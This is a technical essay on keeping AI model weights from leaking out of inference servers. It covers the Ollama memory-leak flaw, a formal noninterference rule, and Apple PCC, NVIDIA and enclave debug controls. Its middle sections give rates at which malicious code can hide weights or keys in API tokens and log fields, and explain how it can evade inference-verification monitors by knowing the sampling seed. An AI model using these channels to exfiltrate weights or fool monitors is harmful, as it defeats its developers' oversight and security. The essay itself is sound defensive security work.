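Ollama, a popular program for running language models locally, had a flaw that could leak the contents of its memory. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) traces the flaw to the code that converts an uploaded model to a more compact number format. This code used the tensor sizes listed in the file without checking them. If the file overstated a size, Ollama read past the end of the data into other parts of its memory and saved what it found in the new model file. An attacker could then use Ollama's feature for publishing models to send that file to another server.

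Cyera says the data at risk include users' prompts, system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model) and environment variables, which often contain passwords and API keys. GCVE's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), which reproduces a summary of Cyera's technical report, says the flaw could leak the program's entire memory. That could include any weights the process held in host memory, but Cyera doesn't report finding any. Most people use Ollama to run openly published models, so the weights are usually not secret. For a company with a private model, leaked credentials for its storage could be the greater danger, as they were at Cariad.

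Ollama does not require a login by default, and Cyera counted about 300,000 servers reachable from the internet. Cyera does not say how many of them attackers reached. The flaw affects versions before 0.17.1, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026). The corrected version compares the stated size of each tensor with the amount of data supplied before converting.

The leaked data left the server in a type of file that is normally many gigabytes. An alarm for unusually large transfers might not go off for such a file, and a search for text patterns could miss secrets that the conversion had turned into compact numbers. A company that serves one model through an API doesn't need a feature that publishes model files, so it can remove that feature from its servers. Cyera also recommends strict limits on where Ollama servers can send data, which would block the final transfer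 even if the memory flaw remained.

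## A formal rule that makes the API the only output

Securing dumps, logs and profilers one tool at a time can leave gaps when new code is added. vLLM's developers, for example, filtered memory addresses out of error messages, then added code that skipped the filter. A formal rule avoids this by setting one condition for everything that leaves the server. People or proof-checking software can then determine whether a design meets it.

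### Noninterference

The rule builds on noninterference, the property that changing a secret never changes what a given observer sees. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the idea, and *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) explains it as a kind of experiment. Several users send commands to a computer, and one of them notes the output. The experimenter then deletes every command from users who should not influence that observer and reruns the remaining commands. If the observer sees anything different, information has leaked. When the secret is stored data, such as a model's weights, the experiment instead compares two runs with the same commands and different secrets.

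Most earlier security models listed who could read and write which data. Rushby points out that a system can follow such a list and still be insecure. A serving program, for example, needs permission to read the weights and to write logs, so it can copy the weights into a log.

Noninterference is harder to check than a list of permissions, because a single run can't show whether the system has it. The number 0.0173 in a log line could be a weight or a response time. Only a comparison with a run that uses different weights would show whether the number depends on them. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026), a survey of computer-checked security proofs, describes the usual proof method, called unwinding. The prover shows that if two runs look the same to the observer before a step, they still look the same after it. If this is true of every possible step, two runs that start out looking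 the same will continue to do so, however long they are.

### A rule relative to the API

Plain noninterference would rule out any useful AI service, because the answers have to depend on the weights. Rushby studied a similar problem in devices that encrypt messages for a network. Readable messages enter one side of the device and encrypted ones leave the other, so the first side has to influence the second. The designer wants all that influence to pass through either the encryption unit or a bypass for the message headers, which network switches need to read. Rushby calls this channel control. In an AI server, the API would be the only allowed channel.

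Channel control was hard to define. Goguen and Meseguer later recognised that their first attempt was incorrect. Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory definition, but argues that the theorem they used to prove systems secure was wrong. Rushby used a computer to check the proof of a replacement theorem.

For an AI server, the rule can take a simpler form. Let w stand for the weights and x for everything that goes into the server: all requests, all operator actions, and the random seeds that the software uses to pick tokens. A(w, x) is the complete set of API responses, and S(w, x) is the complete set of side outputs. The rule is:

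For every x and every pair w, w′, if A(w, x) = A(w′, x), then S(w, x) = S(w′, x).

Under this rule, two sets of weights that give the same answers to the same requests must also produce the same logs, metrics, dumps and other side outputs. The side outputs then reveal nothing about the weights beyond what the answers already reveal.

In other words, the requests and answers alone must determine every side output. This suggests running the logging software on a separate machine that receives only requests and answers. Anything the software writes will then satisfy the rule, even if its programmers are careless.

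The operator would still have to prove that no other data can leave the machine that holds the weights. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (Zhao, 2015) describes separation kernels, which are built for this kind of job. A separation kernel divides a computer into compartments and blocks all communication between them except through channels the designer has listed. Programs must not be able to bypass or alter its checks, and it has to be small enough to prove that it works. The proof then covers a few thousand lines of code instead of the whole serving program.

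Operators can also test for violations by running the server with two sets of weights that give the same answers, apart from small rounding differences. They can make the second set by reordering the units inside a layer, along with the weights that connect them to the next layer. If a side output changes by more than rounding can explain, it depends on the weights in a way that the rule forbids. Passing this test doesn't prove that there are no leaks.

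The rule closely matches a definition in *Output-Sensitive Information Flow Analysis* (Ene, Mounier and Potet, 2019), which divides the observable parts of a program into inputs, outputs and leakage. The definition requires any two runs that start with the same public inputs and end with the same outputs to have the same leakage. For an AI server, the inputs are x, the outputs are the API responses and the leakage is the side outputs.

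Ene and colleagues developed output-sensitive noninterference for cryptographic software, where an attacker may learn secrets by observing which instructions run and which memory addresses they use. In one example, a program compares a typed password with a stored one and erases the stored copy if they differ. An attacker who notices the erasure learns that the password was wrong, but the program returns that result anyway. Output-sensitive noninterference therefore accepts the program, which plain noninterference would reject.

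### A server with two weights

A toy server shows how the rule works. Its model has two weights, each a whole number from 0 to 9. A request consists of two numbers. The server multiplies each number by the corresponding weight and adds the results. It answers "yes" if the total is at least 10 and "no" otherwise.

Suppose the request is (1, 2). With weights 3 and 5, the total is 3 + 10 = 13. With weights 8 and 4, it is 8 + 8 = 16. The answer is "yes" in both cases, so the rule requires every side output to be the same.

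| Side output | With weights 3 and 5 | With weights 8 and 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens in the answer | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| Average activation | 6.5 | 8 | Fails |
| Crash dump | 3, 5 | 8, 4 | Fails |
| Debugger command that reads the first weight | 3 | 8 | Fails |
| Hash of the weights | One long number | A different long number | Fails, but usually harmless |
| Encrypted crash dump | One scrambled file | A different scrambled file | Fails, unless the rule takes computing effort into account |

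The token count passes because anyone who has the answer can count its tokens. If a model writes hidden reasoning before it answers, a log of the number of hidden tokens would break the rule, because two models might give the same answer after 200 and 900 hidden tokens. The log passes if the API also reports that number to the customer, for example on a bill, because the number is then part of the response.

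The average activation contains much less information than a dump, but it still fails because the rule does not distinguish between small and large leaks. The rule is therefore stricter than most operators need, and many useful health checks on a model's internal values would also fail.

The debugger command breaks the rule because x includes operator actions, so both runs include the same command, but it returns different numbers in each. The rule also has to hold for every possible x, so the server breaks it even if operators promise to use the debugger only in emergencies, or never use it at all.

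A hash is a short number that software calculates from a file to identify it. A hash of a model's weights doesn't reveal them unless someone can guess them. In the toy server, an attacker could hash all 100 possible pairs of weights and find the match. Trying every combination is impossible for a real model's full set of weights, but trying every value is easy if the server publishes a separate hash for each weight, because a 16-bit weight has only 65,536 possible values. A hash also lets someone with a suspected copy of the model confirm that it is genuine.

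The encrypted dump fails because different weights produce different files, even though nobody can read them without the key. A computational version of the rule considers only what an attacker could calculate in a realistic amount of time. It requires that a program given the requests and answers, but not the weights, could quickly produce imitation side outputs that no such attacker could tell from the real ones. Random bytes of the right length are a good imitation of an encrypted dump, so the dump passes as long as its length doesn't depend on the weights. The length could depend on them if the server compressed the dump before encrypting it.

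Anyone who receives such dumps and holds the key, such as a chip maker, becomes a second exit for the weights.

The computational version also closes a gap in the original rule. In the toy server, enough "yes" and "no" answers leave only one possible pair of weights. The original rule would then permit a dump of the weights, because the answers already determine them. The same could eventually happen with a real model. If the model chooses from about 130,000 possible tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits of information. A 1 TB model has 8 trillion bits, so it would take at least 470 billion tokens of answers to determine all the weights. A large service could produce that many. Calculating the weights from the answers would probably still be impossible in practice, so a dump would give a thief something new. The computational version forbids the dump because no program could quickly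 produce a convincing imitation of it from the answers alone.

The rule as stated does not cover timing. A and S describe what the server sends, not when, so malicious code could still signal through delays.

### Authorised release

An operator may want to release information that the rule forbids, such as a hash of the weights that shows whether the right model is running. Researchers call this declassification, or authorised release. Rushby's 1992 report includes an early form of it, a trusted "Downgrader" that is the only route from secret to less secret parts of a system.

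The rule can allow such releases if the operator lists them. Let R(w, x) be all the information the operator has chosen to release. The side outputs must then be the same whenever both A and R are the same. If R is a single 256-bit hash, the side outputs can reveal at most 256 bits more about the weights than the answers do. These bits add up over several releases, so the operator can keep a running total. RAND's example cap of 10 GB a year is 80 billion bits, but it limits only how much data leaves, not what the data contains.

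Who controls a release matters as much as its size. A small release becomes dangerous when it can be repeated, as in RAND's example of code that reads out one weight at a time. Even if a diagnostic command reveals only whether a chosen weight is above a chosen number, 16 well-chosen queries are enough to find a 16-bit weight. The operator has to limit how often anyone can use the command, or fix the queries in advance.

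Some programming languages track whether untrusted people can influence a release, which is difficult because the influence can be indirect. *The Duality of Information Flow* (2026) notes that even a function that accepts only trusted data can pick up untrusted information if an untrusted condition determines whether the program calls it. The paper proposes a language that tracks restrictions on such influence in the same way as other dependencies.

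A recent system shows how authorised release can work in an AI service, though it protects users' data and not weights. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built CORDE for AI agents that need to send information to outside services, such as search engines. Anything the program derives from a user's data stays inside the protected machine unless the program first declares it. The process has four steps:

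1. The program wraps each user's data in a special type that ordinary code can't open.
2. To send something out, the program submits the exact contents, the recipient and a reason to a tamper-evident log that the user can read.
3. Once the log confirms the entry, the program receives a second type of object, which it can send once and only to that recipient.
4. Anything that comes back counts as the user's data again, so the program can't pass it on without another declaration.

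These types don't stop code inside a protected section from writing data directly to a file or network connection. Before the program runs, a separate tool checks the protected code and most of the libraries it uses for such writes. The protected sections of the test program had only 184 lines, but the tool had to examine 41,622 statements in a simplified form of the code. This took less than eight minutes. Declaring every disclosure added 0.44 percent to the average time for a task. All 13,402 requests recorded on the receiving side matched a declaration.

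CORDE's method would not transfer easily to weights. Shiina and colleagues treat vLLM as trusted and don't check its code, but vLLM handles the weights. An operator would have to check vLLM and the GPU code it runs, which is a much larger job. CORDE also relies on a provider wanting to avoid being caught. A declaration lets a user discover a disclosure afterwards and complain, but someone who has stolen a model may not care about being discovered once the copy is safe.

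### Errors as a source of leaks

A program can reveal a secret by failing, even if it never copies the secret into a log. Suppose a bug makes the toy server's software crash whenever the first weight is 3. A crash counter that goes from 0 to 1 then reveals that weight.

The counter breaks the rule if it records failures that the customer doesn't see. If the server returns an error to the customer, the failure is part of the API response, and the counter adds nothing. But many services handle a failure by sending the request to another server, perhaps one with different software, so the customer gets a normal answer. The error count then contains information that the answers don't.

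Programming languages designed to control information flow attach a label, such as "secret" or "public", to each value. If a program adds a secret number to a public one, the result is secret. The language must also label the program's current position. When a secret determines which of two branches the program takes, the choice of branch reveals something about the secret, so anything the program writes in that branch counts as secret, even a fixed word. CORDE applies the same principle to data that depends on a user's prompt.

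Errors are harder to track than ordinary branches. When a Python function raises an exception (an error that interrupts the normal order of the program), control may jump to code in a different file. Every line the program skips can then reveal that the error occurred. One solution is to treat everything after a possible secret-dependent error as secret, but soon almost nothing in the program is public. Another is to make the programmer handle the error immediately. A language can also turn the error into an ordinary value with a secret label, which the program carries along without jumping.

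Barthe's survey lists computer-checked work on this problem. Hriţcu and colleagues formalised a method that enforces noninterference at run time in programs with exceptions. Silver and colleagues built a library for proving that a language's labelling rules are sound, including for programs with exceptions. With labels like these, an error trace from code that handles weights would be labelled secret, and the logging software could not write it without an authorised release. The operator might release only an error code from a fixed list. Today's serving software offers no such protection, because Python and NVIDIA's GPU language don't track information this way.

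The definition by Ene and colleagues compares only runs that finish, so it places no condition on a pair of runs in which one finishes and the other crashes or hangs. An AI server needs a stricter version that counts crashes and hangs as results, because that is when dump tools start copying memory.

### How a correct proof can mislead

Interest in security proofs for AI systems is growing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked possible projects. They placed formal verification of security properties, such as protection against unauthorised exfiltration, ninth for importance.

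Researchers have proved that the seL4 kernel, about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification requires. According to Zhao, they found 160 bugs in the code, of which testing had caught only 16. The proofs for some versions also cover noninterference between programs. But a proof applies to a mathematical description of a system, and the real system can leak in ways that the description leaves out.

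If the mathematical description of a server includes its network connection but not its crash dumps, a proof that the weights never leave can be correct for that description even though the real server could leak them through a crash dump. The management controllers and hardware debug ports in AI servers are also easy to overlook. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists three things that none of the kernel's proofs take into account: debugging and profiling interfaces, the kernel's start-up, and the hardware that controls which parts of memory a device can reach. The last matters a great deal for AI because a GPU reads and writes the host's memory directly. The proofs for even a fully verified version of seL4 therefore don't rule out a GPU copying the weights somewhere they shouldn't be.

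**Unverified builds.** Programmers can compile the same source code with different options, and the proof may cover only one combination. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns that a downloaded copy of seL4 is not necessarily a verified kernel. Only two of the configurations on seL4's list have the proof of confidentiality, one for a 32-bit Arm board and one for a RISC-V board. The version for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, which many AI servers use, has a proof that the code works as specified but no proof of confidentiality.

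Debugging options are a common reason that a system differs from its verified version. seL4's `KernelVerificationBuild` setting, on by default, blocks options incompatible with the proofs, though according to the documentation it does not make a kernel verified on its own. Debugging features are also on by default, but the verification setting overrides them, so an engineer who turns it off to investigate a fault gets the debugging features automatically.

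These features can open new outputs. According to seL4's *Debugging guide*, a debug build adds printing over a serial connection and makes the kernel print error messages when certain requests fail. After one type of serious fault, the kernel can also try to print part of the failing program's stack, which holds data for the functions the program is running. The default is 16 words, or 128 bytes on a 64-bit machine, which is far too little for a model but enough for a decryption key. Another option adds a command that lets a user run any code with the kernel's full privileges, and the documentation recommends it for profiling. With that option on, a proof about the original kernel would offer little assurance.

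An operator can reduce this risk by checking which build each server is running, and some hardware can report whether debug mode is on.

**Loose specifications.** A proof can also be correct and complete but fail to rule out leaks because the specification allows too much. If it lets the server send log entries containing any bytes, malicious code could write the whole model to the log without violating the specification. A better specification would limit each entry to a fixed message and a few fields with a small range of values. The relative rule is stricter because it requires those values to depend only on the requests and answers.

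The definition of an API response can also be too loose. If it includes everything that leaves through the API's network port, a memory address in an error message counts as part of the response, and so does a debugging field that someone added and filled with weights. The specification should define a response as the tokens that the model's normal procedure selects, plus a short list of items such as the token count.

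CORDE has a similar weakness. Its log records the exact contents of each disclosure, but a provider could encrypt those contents or use a hidden code. Shiina and colleagues acknowledge this, but assume that a provider would avoid it because others could still examine the suspicious records later.

### Why a single exit matters

Closing the side outputs matters because researchers have begun to develop ways of detecting weights hidden in API responses. A model usually has several reasonable choices for the next token, so malicious code on the server can encode data by choosing among them while the text still reads normally.

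*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes repeating some of the model's work on a trusted machine. The API server records each request and answer with the random seed the model used. A separate verification server then reruns a random sample of these requests with the same seeds. On identical machines, the tokens should nearly always match. Small rounding differences between runs cause some mismatches even when nobody is stealing data, and a thief who wants to avoid detection has to hide data among these.

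Rinberg and colleagues calculate that, for a model with 30 billion parameters, their method would limit the hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of what the traffic could otherwise carry. This would lengthen a theft from about a day to more than 200 days. For this estimate, they assume that the API is the server's only connection to the outside, and they stress that the method can't protect a model by itself.

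Their method leaves the operator to decide how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, propose a way to combine the evidence from many answers. Their monitor starts with a score of 1, which rises when an answer contains an unusual mismatch and falls when it doesn't. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. If its measurements of honest traffic still apply, the chance of any false alarm stays below 1 percent however long the monitor runs.

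In tests on four open models, the monitor detected every simulated theft when the malicious code didn't know the random seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. It was much less reliable when the code knew the seed and could imitate honest mismatches. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected none of these thefts within 250 answers, even when the code hid about 0.03 bits in each token.

At that rate, stealing a whole model through the API is slow. Suppose the thief's accounts receive 100 billion tokens a day. They would carry

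100 billion × 0.0304 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 380 MB a day,

so a 1 TB model would take about seven years, or five months after sixteenfold compression. Ordinary logs could carry the uncompressed model in hours, so even a perfect check on the answers would not slow a thief who can use them. This is the main argument for making the API the only exit.

Small secrets can still get out through the API. Leaking a 256-bit decryption key would take about 8,400 tokens at the same rate. This model's honest answers averaged about 280 tokens, so the key would fit in 30 answers, far fewer than the 250 that passed without an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also warn that such rates are enough to leak small secrets. The operator should therefore erase the decryption key from the server's memory as soon as the weights have loaded.

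Checking the API also creates new side outputs that need protection. The verification server has its own copy of the weights, so its logs and dumps are as dangerous as those of the main servers. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that it could run almost entirely cut off from other networks. The records of requests, answers and seeds satisfy the relative rule because they contain nothing else about the weights. But the seeds can help a thief who reads these records, because Rinberg and colleagues can prove tighter limits on the hidden data when the recipient doesn't know the seeds.

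### What the API itself gives away

The most serious objection to the relative rule is that it doesn't limit what the API can reveal. A server that answered every request with a complete copy of its weights would satisfy the rule, because two different sets of weights would never give the same answers, and so the rule would never require their side outputs to match.

Ene and colleagues accept this limitation in their definition. They aim to show that a program leaks no more than its intended output, not that this output is safe. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude models that reveal their weights as part of their normal behaviour. *Cerium* (2025), a system that runs AI models on encrypted requests, does not claim to prevent model theft through the answers, because customers have to receive them.

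A customer can also train a new model to imitate the answers. This doesn't recover the original weights, but it can copy some of the original model's abilities. The relative rule permits a log of every answer, which would give a thief far more training material than any single customer has. The operator should protect the log for this reason as well as for customers' privacy.

If the API returns the model's exact scores for every possible next token, each response reveals more about the weights than a single chosen token would. The side outputs can then include those scores too, because the rule compares them with whatever the API reveals. An operator who adds such a feature to the API therefore also loosens the limit on logs and dumps, even if nobody changes the logging software.

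## Deployed systems that remove or declare debugging access

Some companies already run AI servers that restrict debugging much more tightly than ordinary servers do. Apple leaves debugging tools out of its servers. AMD, Intel, NVIDIA and Amazon offer hardware protection that permits debugging but reveals it in a signed report, so the owner of the weights can refuse to load them on a machine in debug mode. Both approaches block some of the outputs that the formal rule forbids, but neither proves that a server satisfies the rule.

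### Apple's servers without a shell or debugger

Apple's phones and computers run small AI models themselves and send harder requests to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a group of servers that the company announced in June 2024. The announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, lists five requirements for keeping users' data from everyone else, including Apple's staff, but none for protecting the models from theft.

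When something goes wrong in an ordinary cloud service, administrators can open a remote shell, which lets them run commands on a server from another machine. Apple argues that limits on such access are very hard to enforce while someone is using it. An administrator trying to rescue data from a failing server could copy users' data by mistake, and a criminal could steal the administrator's password. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers therefore have no remote shell or interactive debugger, even for emergencies, and nobody can turn on Developer Mode, the setting that enables debugging features on Apple devices.

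An engineer can't add the missing tools later, because a node runs only programs on a list that Apple has signed. The Secure Enclave, a security processor in Apple's chips, loads the list, and nobody can change the list while the node runs. Programs can't create new machine code as they run. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a review by a security company, points out that many AI libraries do this for speed, so Apple wrote its own serving software in the language Swift. A laboratory that serves its model with Python software would have to replace or rework much of it to follow the same rule.

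The design also limits what a leftover file can reveal. Whenever the Secure Enclave restarts, it generates a new random key for the disk volume that holds working data and doesn't keep the old one. If a program saved its memory to that volume, nobody could read the file after the restart. This doesn't protect a dump that has already left the machine.

### The filter on outgoing logs

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) has no general-purpose logging. Logs and metrics can leave a node only if Apple has specified them in advance, given them a fixed structure and audited them. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, a program called `splunkloggingd` filters the logs. Apple has published the program's source code under a limited-use licence.

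Apple describes the filter as protection against accidental disclosure. How well it would stop a deliberate leak of weights depends on how many different values each log entry can take. Suppose 1,000 nodes each write one entry a second, and the only variable part is one of 16 status codes. Each entry can carry 4 bits, so malicious code could send

1,000 × 86,400 × 4 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 43 MB a day,

and a 1 TB model would take 63 years. If the entry instead contains a 64-bit number, such as a duration, the same theft takes four years, or three months after sixteenfold compression. A fixed structure therefore helps much less if the fields accept any number. Even the status codes could carry a 256-bit decryption key in 64 entries, which one node would write in about a minute.

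A log filter also has to cover every route that text can take. Programs normally have two basic text outputs, one for results and one for errors, which developers can print to without a logging library. In the developer preview of Encrypted Zone, a system for running code in isolated compartments, these outputs bypass the checks on outgoing data. Google calls this gap temporary and plans to either disable the outputs in the production version or make reading them trigger a visible "break glass" event.

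### What outsiders can check

Apple promised to publish the software image of every production version of PCC. It also records a measurement (a hash) of each version's code in a public log that nobody can alter without detection. A user's device encrypts its request only to nodes whose measurements match an entry in that log. If Apple installed a version with a debugger on a node and left it out of the log, devices would not send requests to that node.

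Trail of Bits wrote its review in the week of the announcement, before Apple had released any code. It called the security design excellent but had several reservations:

- Apple had not published the list of fields in its logs, so outsiders couldn't judge what the logs might reveal.
- The logs might contain too little for Apple's own AI staff to notice that a model was performing worse because users' requests had changed.
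- Apple effectively owns the keys behind the attestation reports, so users still have to trust the company.
- Apple's graphics hardware had a flaw called LeftoverLocals, which let one program read data that another had left in a GPU's local memory.

Apple does not appear to have replied directly. The source code it released in October 2024, including the log filter, partly addresses the first point. Apple also released a virtual research environment at the same time, which lets anyone with a suitable Mac run PCC's software, change it and attach a debugger. The environment uses demonstration models, so researchers can debug the server without access to the production weights.

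Live servers may behave differently from the published code. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that outsiders can't rebuild Apple's programs from source to confirm that the Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers run the code Apple published. They also tested the live service by altering the tokens a device uses to show that it may use PCC. When they replaced the signature on one type of token with zeros, the node still accepted it. Apple's published code contains a check that should have rejected the token, but the check was apparently switched off.

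The missing check didn't let Dittmar and colleagues read anyone's data, and they still needed a second, valid token for each request. There is also no sign that Apple has switched off its log filter, but finding a safe filter in the published code wouldn't prove to an outsider that it was active. Apple can also change some PCC settings while a node is running, according to a July 2026 copy of the contents page of Apple's security guide, kept by the tracking service ConductAtlas. A laboratory that copies the design should make sure that none of these settings can let more data through the filter.

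The same contents page lists "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities", so PCC offers its operators some debugging features, although they can't open an interactive session on a node.

Apple pays outsiders who find weaknesses. It offers up to $50,000 for an accidental disclosure through a configuration mistake and up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs any code with any privileges. All the published categories concern users' requests. Apple will consider other serious problems, but it lists no reward for showing how to steal a model.

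### Which protections also work for weights

Some of PCC's measures protect a user's request but not the model weights, because the request is on a node only briefly, while the weights are always there.

| PCC measure | Effect on users' data | Effect on weights |
|---|---|---|
| No shell or debugger | Staff can't read requests | Staff can't read weights either |
| Fixed, audited logs | Requests stay out of the logs | Prevents accidental leaks; slows deliberate ones if fields have few possible values |
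| Deleting data after each request | Little is left to steal | None, because the weights have to stay |
| New disk key after a restart | Old files become unreadable | The same, for dumps on that disk |
| Spreading requests over many nodes | One compromised node sees few requests | None, because one node may hold the whole model |
| Public software images | Researchers can look for leaks | The same, though the code may reveal the model's design |
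| Sending keys only to attested nodes | Other machines can't read requests | Works if the operator does the same with the key to the weights |

Apple protects its model files from tampering the same way it protects the operating system. This ensures that a node runs the right model, but it doesn't keep the weights secret.

The last row of the table is the most useful part of PCC for a laboratory, but it relies on a check by the user's device, which belongs to someone outside Apple who wants the request to stay private. A laboratory protecting its own weights has no such outsider, because its staff write the software, approve it and run the key server. The laboratory has to divide these jobs so that no single employee can both approve a leaking version and give it the key.

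### Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres for its most demanding models. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the hardware as NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with a protection called TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. The ban on privileged access still applies, and Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview period.

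Apple's weights are now on machines owned by another company, a situation confidential computing is designed for. In addition to using that technology, Apple holds itself to inspecting and publishing all the software on the machines, including the parts outside the protected area. For components that could leak users' data, hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software, so a forged report from one vendor would not be enough.

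Apple also keeps certain keys in a separate virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others), where outside input can't reach them. A laboratory could store the key to its weights the same way, which would make error reports and crash dumps from the serving program much less likely to include it.

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) notes that the move to Google Cloud adds independent hardware checks but also requires users to trust more vendors, firmware programs and supply chains.

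### NVIDIA's three modes

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have three settings for confidential computing. The slides *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood* describe them as follows:

- In Off mode, the GPU works normally, and the machine's owner can read its memory.
- In On mode, the protections are active.
- In DevTools mode, the protections are off, but the driver follows the same steps as in On mode, so developers can test and profile their programs realistically.

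In On mode, the GPU works with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor keeps hidden from the rest of the computer. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), a study by IBM Research and Ohio State University, describes how the two exchange data. The GPU sets aside most of its memory, for example 90 percent, as a protected region and blocks direct access from outside. To move data out of the region, the GPU encrypts it and places it in ordinary shared memory, where the virtual machine collects and decrypts it. The computer's owner can copy the shared memory but gets only encrypted data.

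On mode also disables the GPU's performance counters, which record events such as memory accesses. Patterns in these counts can reveal what a program is doing, though the counters don't contain weights. DevTools mode turns the counters back on, and NVIDIA's debugger needs this mode to produce GPU core dumps in confidential computing.

NVIDIA's descriptions of DevTools mode differ. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that all encryption paths remain on and only the counters become available. The slides state that the protections are off. Both can be true if the driver still encrypts its transfers but the GPU no longer blocks other kinds of access. An operator should assume the protections are off and never load secret weights on a GPU in DevTools mode.

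An engineer can't use DevTools mode to inspect a model that is already running, because a change of mode takes effect only when the GPU is reset, which erases the protected memory. The engineer then has to load and decrypt the weights again. The GPU's attestation report shows that DevTools mode is on, so a key server can refuse to release the decryption key.

On mode protects the weights from the machine's owner, but not from software inside the confidential virtual machine. That software uses the weights, and the hardware won't stop it from writing them to a log. An engineer who can log in to the virtual machine could also run commands there. A laboratory therefore needs something like PCC's ban on shells and its log filter inside the virtual machine, as well as NVIDIA's protection around it.

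Large models need several GPUs. On NVIDIA's Hopper generation, one confidential virtual machine can use up to eight GPUs, but the data they exchange over NVIDIA's fast links is not encrypted. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts those links. The 16-GPU model in the earlier example would need two such virtual machines, and the operator would have to protect the network between them separately.

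### A scan of the GPU's registers

A GPU has control registers, small storage locations through which the host computer reads its status and changes its settings. On mode is meant to hide most of them. NVIDIA doesn't publish a full list of what the registers do, so Gu and colleagues measured how many an attacker could still read. They ran a program on two H100 GPUs, one in normal mode and one in On mode, that read the entire 16 MB range of register addresses four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads per GPU.

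| Result of a read | Normal mode | On mode |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | not stated | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of readable values fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042, which is good evidence that the block works on most registers. But a zero doesn't prove that a register is protected, because the GPU returns zero both for registers it hides and for addresses it doesn't use.

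Most of the remaining 1,042 fields are undocumented, and Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain them. All 1,042 together hold about 4 KB, so a single reading could not reveal a useful part of a model. Repeated readings would matter only if code on the GPU could change the values. At least one value does change when a program accesses memory wrongly, because the GPU reports the fault through a buffer and moves a pointer that the host can read in a register. Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because such faults are rare. Malicious code might cause them on purpose to signal the host, but nobody appears to have tested how fast it could do so.

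Gu and colleagues found other gaps around the encrypted data. Commands between the driver and the GPU have unencrypted headers, which sometimes let an observer infer the type of command. In 4,394 recorded memory transfers, the larger ones took noticeably longer, so timing could also leak information. None of these gaps exposed weights. The later slides *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* conclude that the technology "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it", which is mostly reassuring for weights because they are bulk data.

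### Debug settings in processors and enclaves

The confidential virtual machine has its own debug setting, separate from the GPU's, which lets developers find faults in a machine that would otherwise be unreadable from outside. AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. With Amazon's AWS Nitro Enclaves, a customer instead splits off part of a rented virtual machine as an isolated compartment with no disk, no outside network connection and no way to log in.

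| System | Where the debug setting is | What debug mode allows | How a key server can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | A bit in the virtual machine's policy, fixed at launch | The host can have the machine's memory decrypted | The policy appears in the attestation report |
| Intel TDX | A bit in the virtual machine's attributes, fixed at creation | The host can read and change memory and processor state | The attributes appear in the report |
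| AWS Nitro Enclaves | An option when the enclave starts | The customer's main virtual machine can read the enclave's console output | The software measurements in the report are all zeros |
| NVIDIA GPUs | The GPU's mode, fixed until a reset | Profiling and GPU core dumps | The mode appears in the GPU's report |

Amazon's method is the hardest to misuse. An enclave in debug mode reports its measurement as zeros, so a key server that requires a particular measurement rejects it automatically. With AMD and Intel, the software measurement is the same whether debugging is on or off, so the key server's policy must also check the debug bit. A server that checks only the measurement would give the key to a machine whose memory the host can read.

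Nitro Enclaves have no access to GPUs, so they can't serve a large model. A laboratory could still use one for a smaller job, such as running the key server.

### Giving the key only to a machine that can't be debugged

A debug flag in a report protects nothing unless some system acts on it. The operator can make it count by storing the weights only in encrypted form and giving the key to a server only after checking its report:

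1. The server starts, and its hardware measures the software and records the debug settings.
2. Software in the protected virtual machine creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. The private key never leaves the machine's protected memory.
3. The hardware signs an attestation report that contains the measurements, the debug settings and a fingerprint of the public key.
4. The key server checks the signature, compares the measurements with a list of approved versions, and confirms that debugging is off on both the processor and the GPUs. It also checks that the report is new, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
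5. The key server encrypts the key to the weights with the server's public key. Only that virtual machine can decrypt it and load the model.

An engineer can still start a machine with debugging on, but the machine won't receive the weights. The engineer can use an openly published model or random weights instead. This restriction is much stronger than a written policy against debugging in production, because someone rushing to fix an outage can't ignore it.

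The GPU's report needs its own checks. Gu and colleagues describe a verifier that runs inside the confidential virtual machine. It follows a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA, confirms that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of them, and compares up to 64 measurements with NVIDIA's published reference values. The key server can check the GPU's report itself or rely on the virtual machine's software to do so, if that software is an approved version.

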